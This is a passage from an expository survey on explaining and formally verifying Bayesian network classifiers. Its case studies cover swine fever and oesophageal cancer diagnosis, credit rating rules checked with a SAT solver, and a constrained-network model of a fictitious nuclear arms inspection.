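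A prime-implicant explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee.

When A, G, F and M are all on, the minimum-cardinality explanations and the prime-implicant explanations are the same three pairs: F with A, F with G, and F with M.

This agreement follows from monotonicity, which here means that switching a feature on never turns a yes into a no. If F and A are enough for a yes when every other feature is off, they are still enough when other features are on. For a monotone classifier, the minimum-cardinality explanations of a yes are therefore the shortest prime-implicant explanations.

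A decision may also have longer prime-implicant explanations. If all four features are off, one explanation is "F is off" and another is "A, G and M are all off". Only the first is the minimum-cardinality explanation, because it requires the fewest features to stay off.

For classifiers that are not monotone, the two kinds of explanation can differ much more. One of Shih's case studies uses the Windows 95 printing network to decide whether a printer is offline. In the case examined, seven of the 16 features are on and the decision is yes. The only minimum-cardinality explanation is the greyed-out printer icon alone. The shortest prime-implicant explanation also includes that the problem is repeatable and that the graphics are not distorted.

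The first explanation shows only that a greyed-out icon is enough for the diagnosis "offline" when the other 15 features are all off. Because it omits this condition, a technician could easily conclude that the icon always leads to that diagnosis. That conclusion would be wrong, since the icon alone is not a prime-implicant explanation. Minimum-cardinality explanations also depend on which value of a feature the modeller coded as "on", so recoding a feature can change them, but it doesn't change the prime-implicant explanations.

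The same caution applies to the best-known case study in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Its naive Bayes classifier predicts the party of members of the US Congress from their votes with 91.0 percent accuracy. The diagram has 630 nodes, and the case study explains decisions by three yes-votes. This is a minimum-cardinality explanation, so a member with those three yes-votes and no others would have received the same label. It does not guarantee that label for every combination of the member's other votes.

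The diagram's 630 nodes cover 65,536 possible voting records. By the counting argument above, a naive Bayes classifier with 16 two-valued features needs at most 759 nodes, so this diagram is near the worst case. A reader is unlikely to understand the classifier from the diagram, but an analyst can follow one member's record through it in at most 16 steps, and an algorithm can use the whole diagram to find the explanations.

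The explanations describe how the classifier decides, so they are just as exact when its label is wrong. For roughly nine members in a hundred, three yes-votes would correctly explain why the classifier assigned the wrong label.

### Checking the whole classifier

The same diagrams support verification. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) presents case studies in medical diagnosis and educational assessment, and Shih describes four properties that an algorithm can check:

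- Robustness is the smallest number of features that would have to change for the decision to change. For example, it shows whether a student who passed was one question away from failing.
- A feature is irrelevant if changing it never changes any decision. If the diagram is fully reduced, an irrelevant feature does not appear in it at all.
- Monotonicity matters when an analyst expects that a student who answers more questions correctly should never do worse.
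- Unateness is a weaker version. Each feature may push the decision in only one direction, but the direction can differ from feature to feature.

Computing robustness takes a single pass through the diagram. At each node, the algorithm takes the smaller of the number of changes needed if the feature keeps its value and one plus the number needed if it doesn't. In the four-feature classifier, every case classified yes has a robustness of 1, because switching F off always changes the answer to no. The case with all features off has a robustness of 2.

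The educational example is a tutoring network that decides whether a student has learned to solve problems in kinematics, the physics of motion. Shih finds that its classifier, which has 24 features, is monotone. One student who gets a yes has five features on. The minimum-cardinality explanation keeps three of them: the student tried kinematics for acceleration, for duration and for displacement. Because the classifier is monotone, these three also guarantee a yes regardless of the other 21 features. A teacher can compare this rule with what kinematics requires, which would be difficult with a list of probabilities.

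This diagram has only 47 nodes, but compiling it took more than three hours. Shih also compiled three classifiers from cpcs54, a network for internal medicine with 13 features. Their diagrams have 13, 25 and 92 nodes, and none took more than 69 seconds to compile. These small diagrams suggest that some networks with dozens of variables and elaborate tables make quite simple decisions.

The checks assume that the class is a root of the network and the features are leaves. They cover every combination of features, including those with almost no probability under the network. A guarantee that holds for all combinations is safe to rely on, but a failure may involve a case that will never occur. An analyst should therefore compute the probability of a counterexample before changing the model.

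### Explanations without a diagram

An analyst who wants only one explanation may not need to compile the classifier. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds one prime-implicant explanation of a naive Bayes classifier in log-linear time, about the time it takes to sort the features.

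The algorithm can be this fast because taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum. Suppose an applicant with four features has a total 5.5 points above the cut-off. Changing each feature on its own to its least favourable value would lower the total by 1, 2, 4 and 6 points respectively. The algorithm frees the features in this order while the total stays above the cut-off. It can free the first two, which together could lower the total by 3 points, but freeing the third would bring the possible reduction to 7. The third and fourth features are therefore an explanation.

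The second and fourth features form another explanation of the same length, because freeing the first and third takes away 5 points. Both explanations are correct, and the definition does not favour either. If a university applicant asks why she got in, the answer may depend on the order in which a program happened to try the features. Marques-Silva and colleagues can list all the explanations with a limited wait between them, but there may be too many to read.

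A different approach combines the prime-implicant explanations into one formula, called the complete reason. When A, G, F and M are all on, the complete reason for the yes is "F, and at least one of A, G and M". The three prime-implicant explanations follow from this formula, and so do the ways to turn the yes into a no, which are switching off F or switching off all of A, G and M. For a person who wants to know what would have to change, these ways are probably more useful than the prime-implicant explanations.

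Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, present a compiler that produces logical circuits in which the branches of every "or" share no variables. An algorithm can read the complete reason off such a circuit in linear time. The compiler accepts classes with more than two values and is much faster than the 2019 algorithm. It can also use several variables together, each with any number of values, to separate the features, whereas the 2019 algorithm needs a single two-valued variable.

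Much of the compiler's work is finding features it can ignore. In the student network, Grade separates Letter from Test and Intelligence. With a low Test score, low intelligence is more probable than high at every grade. The closest case is an A, where the joint probabilities are 0.133 for low and 0.044 for high. With a high score, high intelligence is more probable at every grade. The closest case is a C, where the joint probabilities are 0.022 for high and 0.016 for low. No letter can therefore reverse either result, so the compiler settles both without expanding Letter.

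Other methods query a classifier without looking at its structure. They can handle larger models, but as Zhang and Darwiche point out, their explanations are approximate and come without guarantees.

Probabilistic explanations have to preserve the decision only with a chosen probability, not in every case. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) develops methods for finding them in naive Bayes classifiers, decision trees and other models. In the four-feature classifier, F alone is enough for a yes in seven of the eight combinations of the other features. When those combinations are weighted by the network's probabilities, F alone leads to a yes 97 percent of the time. The strict explanations add a second feature to cover the remaining 3 percent. For many readers, "because F was on" may be the better explanation, since it is shorter and nearly right.

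### What the threshold removes

In the university-admissions example from *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, one applicant has a probability of 0.5642 and another 0.9971, and both get a yes. The diagram does not record this difference. An admissions officer with one place left would want to know it, as would anyone choosing which cases to review.

Robustness recovers a little of this information, but it counts features without weighting them by how much each one matters. In the four-feature classifier, the weakest yes has a probability of 0.524 and the strongest has 0.673, but both have a robustness of 1.

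The explanations also depend on the threshold, although none of them includes it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves only three of the 16 combinations with a yes, and the rule becomes "A and F, and at least one of G and M". Feature A, previously one of three alternatives, is now required, even though no probability in the network has changed. The explanations may therefore partly reflect someone's habit of setting the threshold at 0.5.

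Conversely, tables can change without affecting the diagram. The prior probability of the class in this network is 0.5, but any value from 0.476 to 0.516 would give the same decisions. Small errors in the tables may therefore not matter to an analyst who cares only about decisions. But checking the diagram cannot confirm the numbers in the tables, since networks with different tables can share the same decision function.

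*Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks* builds on the same-decision probability, which keeps some of the missing information. It is the probability that a decision would stay the same if the analyst also learned the unobserved features. Suppose the recruiter knows only that the letter is strong. The probability of high intelligence is then 0.458, so the decision is no. A high Test score would change it to yes, and 39.4 percent of students with a strong letter have one. The same-decision probability is therefore 0.606, and the recruiter has good reason to ask for the score. Once every feature is known, however, the measure is 1 for every decision. It cannot distinguish the applicant at 0.5642 from the one at 0.9971, so the admissions officer would have to compute the probabilities from the network.

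## Networks checked against what experts expect

An algorithm can check many properties of a compiled classifier, but someone first has to decide which properties the classifier should have. In medicine, experts often state such properties unprompted, as when a vet remarks that skin bleeding always makes swine fever more likely. Linda van der Gaag's group at Utrecht University turned such expectations into specifications for two disease networks, and Stepka and colleagues did something similar with lending rules. These specifications come from beliefs about the world, so when a network violates one, either the network or the belief may be wrong.

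### Two kinds of monotonicity

The vet's remark is a claim of monotonicity. Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders (2012) define two versions in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks*, which first appeared in 2004. Both assume that the values of every variable have an order, such as absent before present or mild before severe. One set of findings is higher than another if at least one finding is higher and none is lower. A pig with fever and skin bleeding therefore ranks above a pig with fever alone, but if one pig has only fever and another has only skin bleeding, neither ranks above the other.

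A network is isotone in distribution if higher findings never make the output less likely to exceed any given value. It is isotone in mode if higher findings never lower the most probable output value. The same properties in the opposite direction are called antitone.

The student network is isotone in distribution if Intelligence is the output and Test and Letter are the findings, because a better test score or a better letter always raises the probability of high intelligence.

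The two versions can give different results. Suppose worse symptoms change the probabilities of a mild, moderate and severe disease from 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 to 0, 0.55 and 0.45. The higher values have become more likely, so the change is isotone in distribution. But the most probable value has dropped from severe to moderate, so a doctor who sees only the most probable diagnosis would see a less serious disease when the symptoms are worse.

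For a yes-or-no output, isotonicity in distribution implies isotonicity in mode, but not the reverse. If worse symptoms lower the probability of a disease from 0.4 to 0.1, the most probable value is "no" both times, so a check of the mode misses the violation. The monotonicity checks that Shih ran on compiled classifiers can miss such violations too, because a diagram records the decisions at only one threshold, while isotonicity in distribution requires monotone decisions at every threshold.

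### Why an exact check is expensive

Comparing combinations that differ in a single finding is enough, because larger changes are made up of single ones. But 21 two-valued findings still give about 22 million such pairs. A fast method that works for every network is unlikely to exist, since Van der Gaag and colleagues prove that checking isotonicity in mode is co-NP^PP-complete, and still co-NP-complete on polytrees. A similar result follows for isotonicity in distribution.

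Their proof shows that a fast monotonicity checker could also solve a version of the MAP problem. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether any combination of findings makes an event e more probable than p, where p is at most one half. The proof adds three yes-or-no nodes to the network:

- A is yes whenever e happens, and otherwise with probability (½ − p) / (1 − p). This number makes A more probable than not exactly when e has a probability above p.
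- B is a new finding with no parents.
- C is the new output. It is yes if A is yes and B is no.

Switching B from no to yes always forces C to no. This lowers the most probable value of C only if that value was yes before, which happens only if some combination of findings pushes e above p. The new network therefore violates monotonicity exactly when the answer to the analyst's question is yes.

Verifying monotonicity is hard in the worst case, but Rietbergen, van der Gaag and Bodlaender (2014), in *Provisional propagation for verifying monotonicity of Bayesian networks*, present an algorithm that substantially reduces the running time. They argue that it may make the check feasible for a range of networks in practical use.

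### A test that uses only signs

The 2004 paper offers a test that needs less computation and uses only the direction of each influence, not its size. The algorithm gives an arrow a plus if a higher value of the parent makes higher values of the child more likely, whatever the values of the other parents. The arrow gets a minus if the effect is always the opposite, a zero if there is no effect, and a question mark if the direction depends on the other parents.

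Signs along a trail multiply like the signs of numbers, so two minuses give a plus. If two trails connect a finding with the output, their signs are then combined. Two pluses give a plus, but a plus and a minus give a question mark, because the signs do not show which effect is stronger.

In the student network, the arrows from Intelligence to Grade, from Grade to Letter and from Intelligence to Test all get a plus sign. Signs apply in both directions along an arrow, so Letter and Test each have a positive influence on Intelligence. The algorithm determines that the network is isotone in both without computing any conditional probabilities given the findings.

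An influence marked with a question mark may still match what experts expect. In one of the paper's examples, a higher finding raises the probability of the output for one value of a hidden variable and lowers it for the other. Bounds on the hidden variable's probability put the output's probability between 0.67 and 0.69 with the higher finding and between 0.47 and 0.57 with the lower one, so the overall influence is positive. Computing such bounds can take exponential time, but an analyst can stop once they are tight enough.

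The opposite error is more serious. Van der Gaag and colleagues state that the algorithm never returns a wrong verdict, because positive influences from each finding separately guarantee isotonicity for all findings together. A small network with invented numbers shows that this guarantee can fail. Suppose 1 percent of pigs have swine fever and, independently, 20 percent have a gut infection. Malaise occurs in 80 percent of pigs with either disease and in 5 percent of the others. Abnormal faeces occur in 80 percent of pigs with a gut infection, in 30 percent of those with swine fever alone and in 5 percent of those with neither. All the arrows get a plus, and each sign of illness makes swine fever more likely when it is the only thing the vet knows. Together they behave differently:

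| Malaise | Abnormal faeces | Probability of swine fever |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.002 |
| no | yes | 0.011 |
| yes | no | 0.065 |
| yes | yes | 0.024 |

In a pig with malaise, abnormal faeces lower the probability of swine fever from 0.065 to 0.024. They raise the probability of a gut infection from 0.43 to 0.97, and the infection is enough to explain the malaise. The proof of the guarantee doesn't account for this, because it holds the probabilities of hidden variables fixed while one finding changes. A violation is also not always a mistake. If the example's invented numbers were true of real pigs, a vet who expected the probability of swine fever to rise would be wrong.

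### The oesophageal cancer network

Van der Gaag and colleagues tried the sign test on a network that determines the stage of a patient's oesophageal cancer. They had built the network with specialists from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and evaluated it on the records of 156 patients. It gave the right stage for about 85 percent of them but did badly on one class of patients.

The network has 23 variables for the results of diagnostic tests. Medical knowledge suggests that the stage should be monotone in 21 of them, while the values of the other two have no natural order. For the experiment, the group reduced every variable in the network to two values. The algorithm found the expected direction for 19 of the 21 results and returned a question mark for the remaining two.

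Closer examination confirmed that the network violated the expected monotonicity for both, and that the violation explained its poor results for the class of patients already identified. This is good evidence that the network was wrong rather than the expectation, because patient records and medical knowledge pointed to the same fault. The monotonicity check helped to find the cause of the poor results that the records had already revealed.

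The 19 positive verdicts are less certain because they depend on the guarantee that fails in the pig example. They are reliable only if test results in the cancer network do not similarly explain one another away.

### Eighty comparisons reduced to four

In *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts*, van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2008) compared the probabilities themselves in a real swine fever network. The network is meant to help vets who visit a farm with unexplained illness detect classical swine fever before the virus spreads between herds. In a series of interviews, two experts supplied the network's 42-variable structure and its more than 2,400 probabilities. They also repeatedly made remarks such as "Observing skin haemorrhages always makes classical swine fever more likely."

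The group questioned these remarks, so its method has to test them as well as the network. Educational research suggests that people readily apply an intuitive rule of "more of the input, more of the output", and experts form their rules from experience, which may not cover every combination of signs.

The first step is to choose a few findings, because the number of combinations doubles with each one added. The case study uses abnormal faeces, ataxia (an unsteady gait), fever, malaise and skin haemorrhages. A program arranges the 32 possible combinations in a lattice, with "no signs" at the bottom and "all five signs" at the top. A link connects two combinations if the upper one adds exactly one sign to the lower one. With n signs there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ links, so five signs give 80.

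The other observable variables also need values, so the group set them to describe an otherwise healthy suckling piglet. Most signs are rare, and people who read a description of a sick animal assume it has no signs beyond those listed. But the results hold only for this context, so an older pig or a piglet with a cough would require another lattice.

The program then computed the probability that the virus was in the piglet's blood for all 32 combinations. Adding fever to abnormal faeces and skin haemorrhages, for example, raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.017, as expected. The probability fell along four of the 80 links, all of which added abnormal faeces to a combination that already included ataxia and malaise. The largest drop was from 0.017 to 0.014.

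When ataxia and malaise are present, fever and skin haemorrhages can each be present or absent, which gives four cases, and the violation occurred in all of them. The group could therefore condense the four cases into the single statement that, in a piglet with ataxia and malaise, abnormal faeces wrongly count against swine fever. They call the smallest combination of signs at which the violation starts, here ataxia and malaise, the context of offence. This is much more useful to someone repairing the network than four separate counterexamples, because it suggests a single cause.

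### What the vets made of the violations

Two vets who had not helped build the network then judged the four violations. For each violation, they compared a pair of cards, each describing a pig by its abnormal signs only, and had to say which pig was more likely to have swine fever. They saw no probabilities, since experts tend to find it easier to compare two cases than to estimate a probability for one.

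Both vets independently and confidently chose the pig with abnormal faeces every time. They explained that ataxia combined with abnormal faeces points especially to swine fever. They could think of no other disease within the network's scope that was more likely to produce the combination, so they saw no alternative explanation like the gut infection in the invented example. They judged all four violations to be errors in the network.

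Four out of four is weaker evidence than it seems, because in every pair one pig had all the signs of the other and one more. Anyone who followed the rule "more input, more output" would have given the same answers. The vets' specific reason is some evidence that they did not simply follow this rule, and so is their comment that reasoning about infectious animal diseases is not monotone in general. Both vets could easily give examples in which a further sign made a disease neither consistently more nor consistently less likely.

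Van der Gaag and colleagues didn't show either vet the other 76 pairs, because 80 comparisons would take too long and irritate the experts. They assumed that the expected order was right wherever the network followed it. One vet also thought that more than six signs would be pointless, as a pig with that many would be dead. Limiting the comparisons is sensible, but the method then can't find a mistake that the network shares with the original experts. For example, if a further sign should lower the probability of swine fever but the network raises it, as expected, nobody will ask the vets about it.

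The check also treats every drop alike, however small. A drop of 0.003 would hardly change what a vet does on a farm, but it is useful to find because the same tables might produce a larger error in another context.

### Experts agree on order more than on numbers

Whether to trust an expectation over the network's numbers depends partly on how widely experts share it. In *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts*, Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2012) put some of the swine fever network's questions to 38 pig experts in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland. A single Dutch expert had supplied the original probabilities.

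The numbers varied widely. Estimates of the probability that a pig in the early stages of swine fever, with no other infection, has tear marks from inflamed eyes ranged from 0.15 to 0.95. The Dutch expert had put the probability of snivelling in a pig with an upper airway infection at 0.20, which is below all 31 numerical estimates from the other countries. Some of the variation may come from the meetings. In one country, the experts objected that swine fever did not exist there, and a faulty translation may have led them to estimate the opposite probability.

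The order of the estimates was more stable. Of the 29 experts who estimated the probability of snivelling both with and without an airway infection, 28 made it at least as likely with one. A harder test compared four probabilities of tear marks: with no other infection, with a gut infection, with a respiratory infection, and with both. In this test, 18 of 29 experts (62 percent) gave the expected order, which is far more than the roughly 4 percent expected from random guesses but still well short of a consensus. In most of the errors, experts seem to have adjusted by the wrong amount from one estimate to the next rather than disagreed about direction.

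These results support asking experts to put probabilities in order before asking them for numbers, but they don't directly support the monotonicity of a diagnosis. The experts compared entries in probability tables, such as the probability of a clinical sign given a disease, which confirmed whether individual arrows were positive or negative. In the invented pig example, every arrow has the direction of influence an expert would expect, but the diagnosis still isn't monotone.

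### If-then rules for a SAT solver

Stepka and colleagues let an analyst state expectations as rules about decisions, such as a rule that every applicant with certain characteristics receives a positive credit rating. Their program compiles the network into a decision diagram with the 2019 algorithm by Shih, Choi and Darwiche and then translates the diagram into a logical formula for a SAT solver.

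The formula has a true-or-false variable for each node and edge of the diagram and each value of every feature. Its clauses allow only one active node at each level and connect an active node and a feature value to the edge that leads onward. Each assignment that satisfies the formula therefore describes one applicant's path through the diagram.

To check a rule, the program adds the rule's conditions and the opposite of its conclusion to the formula. The solver then searches for an applicant who meets the conditions but receives the wrong rating. If it finds one, the formula is satisfiable and the applicant is a counterexample to the rule. The solver can also list further counterexamples. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the rule holds for every combination of the remaining features.

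The approach is fast once the diagram exists. Compilation took 2 seconds for the two smallest of five test networks, 220 seconds for a 37-variable network of medical alarms and 280 seconds for the 76-variable printing network. Translation into logic took at most 0.02 seconds, and a check took at most 6.6 seconds on average.

An algorithm can check a simple if-then rule by following paths through the diagram, without a SAT solver. Translating the network into logic is useful when an analyst wants to combine it with other components whose behaviour is also available as logic, which is one of the reasons Stepka and colleagues give for the translation.

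### Ten credit networks and eleven rules

For their case study, Stepka and colleagues imagined a bank that has to prove to a regulator that its credit model follows certain norms. They trained ten networks on 70 percent of a dataset of 10,000 credit records, using a training method that involved some random choices. They then wrote 11 "expert rules" and checked each network against all of them. They also checked the effect of an applicant's assets.

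| Network | Rules that hold | Compliance | Accuracy on test data | Check on assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN0 | 0 | 0% | 70.03% | passes |
| BN1 | 1 | 9.1% | 72.43% | passes |
| BN2 | 0 | 0% | 70.03% | passes |
| BN3 | 0 | 0% | 68.10% | passes |
| BN4 | 7 | 63.6% | 72.30% | fails |
| BN5 | 2 | 18.2% | 72.33% | fails |
| BN6 | 0 | 0% | 72.37% | passes |
| BN7 | 3 | 27.3% | 72.27% | fails |
| BN8 | 0 | 0% | 72.40% | passes |
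| BN9 | 4 | 36.4% | 68.10% | passes |

Accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a network follows the rules. BN8 satisfies none of the rules and BN4 satisfies seven, yet their accuracy differs by only a tenth of a percentage point, or three of the 3,000 test applicants. Stepka and colleagues conclude that a model can follow the rules without being less accurate, which is true of these ten networks.

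However, compliance is a weaker sign of quality than it may seem, because all 11 rules require a positive rating. A model that called everybody creditworthy would score 100 percent. Rules 4 and 10 are identical in the published list, so there are only ten distinct rules, of which BN4 satisfies seven.

### One rule that holds and one that fails

The case study illustrates both outcomes with BN4, which satisfies rule 0 but not rule 4. The rules use numerical codes for the values of each feature:

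| Feature | Rule 0 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | above 0 | above 0 |
| Debt | above 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of debt to income | above 0 | above 0 |
| Assets | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Net worth | any | 0 or 1 |
| Profession | 0 | 0 |
| Future income | above 0 | above 0 |
| Age | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Payment history, work history, income | any | any |
| Required rating | positive | positive |

For rule 0, the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, so BN4 gives a positive rating whenever the listed conditions hold, whatever the applicant's net worth, income, payment history and work history. For rule 4, the solver finds counterexamples, which are applicants with a negative rating. One has age code 0, debt code 0 and profession code 0, and another has age code 1 instead.

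Together, the two results imply that raising the debt code from 0 to 1 would change some applicants' ratings from negative to positive, which Stepka and colleagues do not mention. Any counterexample to rule 4 has a debt code of 0 and a negative rating. With a debt code of 1, the same applicant would meet every condition of rule 0, so BN4 must give a positive rating. Elsewhere in the case study, a debt code of 0 stands for "no debt". If it means the same here, BN4 gives some debt-free people a negative rating and would give them a positive one if they owed money.

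Few bankers would want this, but its cause is unclear. The training data may contain too few such applicants for reliable estimates. Another bank may already have found the people with debts trustworthy. Or the rules may be based on the wrong order of the codes. A single failed rule shows only that BN4 classifies some applicants unexpectedly, but comparing two similar rules shows which feature to investigate.

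### A monotonicity check with a loose definition

The check on assets concerns people of high net worth who have no debt, a steady work history in a profession with middling pay and an excellent repayment record. For such a person, the rating should change at most once as assets go from poor to average to wealthy. The program creates three copies of the model with increasing values for assets, then uses the solver to search for a rating that goes from positive to negative and back, or from negative to positive and back. It found such a pattern in BN4, BN5 and BN7. The networks that fail this check include the one that follows the most rules, while all five networks that follow none of the rules pass.

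The written definition requires the decision to be both positively and negatively monotonic, which is only possible if the decision never changes, but the algorithm accepts either direction. A network that gave poor applicants a positive rating and wealthy ones a negative rating would therefore pass, although the bank surely wants the opposite. A feature with only two values always passes, because the forbidden patterns need three. Van der Gaag's definitions avoid both problems because the analyst has to state the expected direction.

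Another gap in the printed algorithm is that it fixes the five characteristics in the profile but lets the three copies differ in other features, such as age and income. The solver could then combine a young applicant with poor assets, an old one with average assets and a rich one with high assets, and report a violation unrelated to assets. Unless the released program requires these other features to match, an analyst should check that the three applicants in a counterexample have the same features apart from assets before concluding that the network is at fault.

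### Is the network wrong, or the rule?

Nobody has answered this question for the credit networks. The bank was imaginary, and no credit expert judged the counterexamples, although Stepka and colleagues suggest showing such cases to experts. Some of the rules look doubtful. Rule 4 requires a positive rating for people with the lowest code for assets and a low or middling code for net worth, even if their payment history is the worst possible. A bank might prefer a network that breaks this rule, as BN4 does. A counterexample may also describe a kind of applicant the bank will never see, so its probability matters here too.

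The credit data could help to decide whether the network or the rule is wrong, because each record includes the person's actual creditworthiness. An analyst could select everyone who meets the conditions of rule 4 and count how many were creditworthy. If nearly all were, the counterexamples would point to an error in the network. If many were not, the rule would be too strong. If hardly anyone met the conditions, the data would give little support to either, and someone who knows about lending would have to decide. The two vets mattered so much to the swine fever group because it had no such data for its disputed cases.

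Newer compilers may let analysts check more kinds of rules. Stepka and colleagues plan to extend their method to more than two classes, such as low, medium and high risk. The 2026 compiler by Zhang and Darwiche already handles more than two classes, but it produces logical circuits, so the translation into SAT would have to change.

Once an analyst is convinced that an expectation is right, they can build it into the network. Rietbergen (2010), in *Restoring monotonicity in Bayesian networks*, looks for a single table entry whose change removes all violations, though there may be none. Feelders and van der Gaag, in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters Under Order Constraints*, instead impose the experts' signs while an algorithm learns the tables from data, and report a better fit for a small medical network. It matters that the check comes first, because once an expectation has shaped the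 tables, the network's agreement with it is no longer independent evidence for either, and a failed check can no longer expose a mistaken expectation.

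## An arms inspection model with unknown probabilities

The swine fever group could ask vets about a doubtful result, and a bank could look at its credit records, but there is hardly any data on how a country would cheat in a nuclear arms inspection. Many entries in the probability tables would therefore be guesses. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) uses networks in which such entries can be left open. An entry in a constrained Bayesian network can be a symbol or an arithmetic expression, and the analyst states only what is known about the symbols. Beaumont and Huth want to know what holds for all the values that are still possible, while Salmani and Katoen left entries unknown in order to find values that meet a constraint.

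### The inspection

The case study involves two fictitious countries. The host presents a closed box and declares that it contains a nuclear weapon. The inspectors must judge whether this is true without seeing the item, because its design is secret. They rely on an information barrier, a gamma-ray detector with electronics that shows only a green or a red light. Green means the detector found plutonium with a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and any other result gives red. Britain and Norway explored a similar scenario in 2007, and the device's error rates in the network come from experiments with that project's detector.

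The host builds the measuring devices and could tamper with them, put a surrogate source of plutonium in the box instead of a weapon, or do both. As a safeguard, the inspectors choose one or two devices from a pool for the measurement and take some of the unused ones away to check for tampering, a step called authentication. They are not allowed to examine the devices they have used, which might still contain secret information. If the host has tampered with one of ten devices, authenticating one gives the inspectors a 10 percent chance of picking it, and authenticating five gives them a 50 percent chance. Even if they pick it, they may not recognise the tampering.

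The network is based on a design by a research group at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). Beaumont, Day and colleagues, in *An in-depth case study*, describe it in more detail. Its variables include:

- the numbers of devices in the pool, tampered with, used and authenticated
- whether the item is a weapon, its plutonium ratio and the colour of the light
- the inspectors' ability to recognise tampering, and whether they find any
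- whether the host cheats, and by which method
- whether a portal monitor checks for radioactive material going in or out of the facility

The largest tables have thousands of entries. Some entries come from experiments or from calculating the chances of drawing particular devices from a pool, but the modellers chose others somewhat arbitrarily. The inspecting country has to decide how many devices to authenticate, how much to invest in better authentication and whether it needs a portal monitor.

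### Symbols in place of numbers

Two variables from the student network, Intelligence and Test, are enough to show how the formalism works. Suppose nobody knows exactly how often students of low intelligence get a high score. The analyst replaces the 0.05 in that row with x and the 0.95 with 1 − x, and adds the constraint that x lies between 0.02 and 0.1. The other entries keep their textbook values. If m is the probability of high intelligence given a high score, then

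m = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7x)

This falls from 0.945 at x = 0.02 to 0.774 at x = 0.1. The textbook value of 0.05 gives 0.873.

The constrained network represents every ordinary Bayesian network that results from replacing x with a permitted number. A statement *must* hold if it is true in all of these networks, and it *may* hold if it is true in at least one. A statement therefore must hold exactly when its negation is true in none of them. In the example, m must exceed 0.75. It may exceed 0.9, which happens when x is below about 0.038, but it cannot exceed 0.95.

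Symbols can express more than a separate interval for each entry, because the same symbol can appear in several tables. In a small example about wet lawns, Beaumont and Huth give rain the probability x and a running sprinkler the probability 0.5x, so rain is always twice as likely. Constraints can also contain "or", for example to state that a probability is either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Credal networks, an older formalism for sets of distributions, use convex sets, which cannot leave out the middle of an interval.

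Contradictory constraints leave the set of networks empty, so every statement, even an absurd one, holds trivially for all networks in it. The tool therefore reports a contradiction instead of a bound.

### How the solver finds a bound

The tool first runs a standard inference algorithm with symbols in place of some numbers, which produces a formula for the query. It then passes the formula and the constraints to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic. Z3 determines whether any real numbers satisfy all the conditions and, if so, returns an example, called a witness. To verify that m must exceed 0.75, the tool uses Z3 to search for a permitted x that makes m at most 0.75, and Z3 finds that none exists.

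To find the maximum of m, the tool asks a series of such questions. Suppose the first witness is x = 0.05, which gives m = 0.873. The tool asks whether m can be at least twice as large, 1.745. It can't, so the maximum lies between these two numbers. The tool then repeatedly tests the midpoint:

| Can m be at least ... | Answer | The maximum is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.309 | no | 0.873 and 1.309 |
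| 1.091 | no | 0.873 and 1.091 |
| 0.982 | no | 0.873 and 0.982 |
| 0.927 | yes | 0.927 and 0.982 |
| 0.955 | no | 0.927 and 0.955 |
| 0.941 | yes | 0.941 and 0.955 |

The first two midpoints are wasted here, since no probability exceeds 1, but the algorithm also has to work for expressions that are not probabilities. Reaching the case study's accuracy of eight decimals would take 27 midpoint tests. The bounds hold for the whole set of networks, even if the formula has several peaks, whereas a search that only makes small improvements could stop at the wrong peak.

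### When the cheating method is unknown

In the case study, a host that cheats only tampers with devices with probability x, only uses a surrogate source with probability y, and does both with probability u. The analyst assumes only that these probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The solver calculates that the probability of the inspectors finding a tampered device is between practically 0 and 0.197.

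The published bounds all fit the formula 0.197 × (1 − y), where y is the probability that the host only uses a surrogate source. In that case there is no tampering to find. The split of the remaining probability between x and u does not affect the result. An analyst could get the same bounds without a solver, because the three symbols are all in one row of one table, which makes the answer linear in them. Three ordinary queries, one for each method, would give about 0.197, 0 and 0.197. The analyst could also see from these results why the range is what it is, which is not clear from the two bounds alone.

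Beaumont and Huth then ask how far x can vary while the probability stays within 0.01 of its maximum. The solver returns practically the whole range from 0 to 1. They conclude that the probability is insensitive to x, and state as logically valid that it stays within 0.01 of the maximum for every x in this range. This is false, because the probability is only about 0.099 when x and y are both close to 0.5. The solver showed that the probability *can* be near its maximum for almost any x if u compensates, but they took this to mean that it must be. Their claim about u has the same flaw. Their claim about y is correct, since keeping y below 0.0507 keeps the probability within 0.01 of the maximum whatever x and u are.

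Their practical advice is still sound. Authentication cannot reveal a surrogate source, so the inspectors should have a portal monitor as well.

### One device or five

Another question is whether authenticating five devices instead of one is worth the cost. Here the analyst assumes that the host is cheating but does not know how good the inspectors are at recognising tampering. Their ability is medium with probability 0.3333, and an unknown part of the remaining 0.6667 belongs to "good" and the rest to "poor". The tool combines two copies of the network, one for each number of devices, and gives each copy its own symbol for good ability. It then bounds the probability of finding tampering with one device minus the probability with five:

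| Constraint on the two symbols | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.307 | 0.071 |
| Both between 0.467 and 0.667 | −0.142 | −0.028 |
| Equal | −0.165 | −0.071 |

Without a constraint, the range includes zero, so it does not settle whether examining one device or five is better. One device is better only if the inspectors are much better at examining one device than at examining five. If the same team would do the inspection in either case, the symbols should be equal. Beaumont and colleagues give the values for this case, and examining five devices is always better by at least seven percentage points. The analyst still does not know how good the inspectors are, only that they are equally good in both copies.

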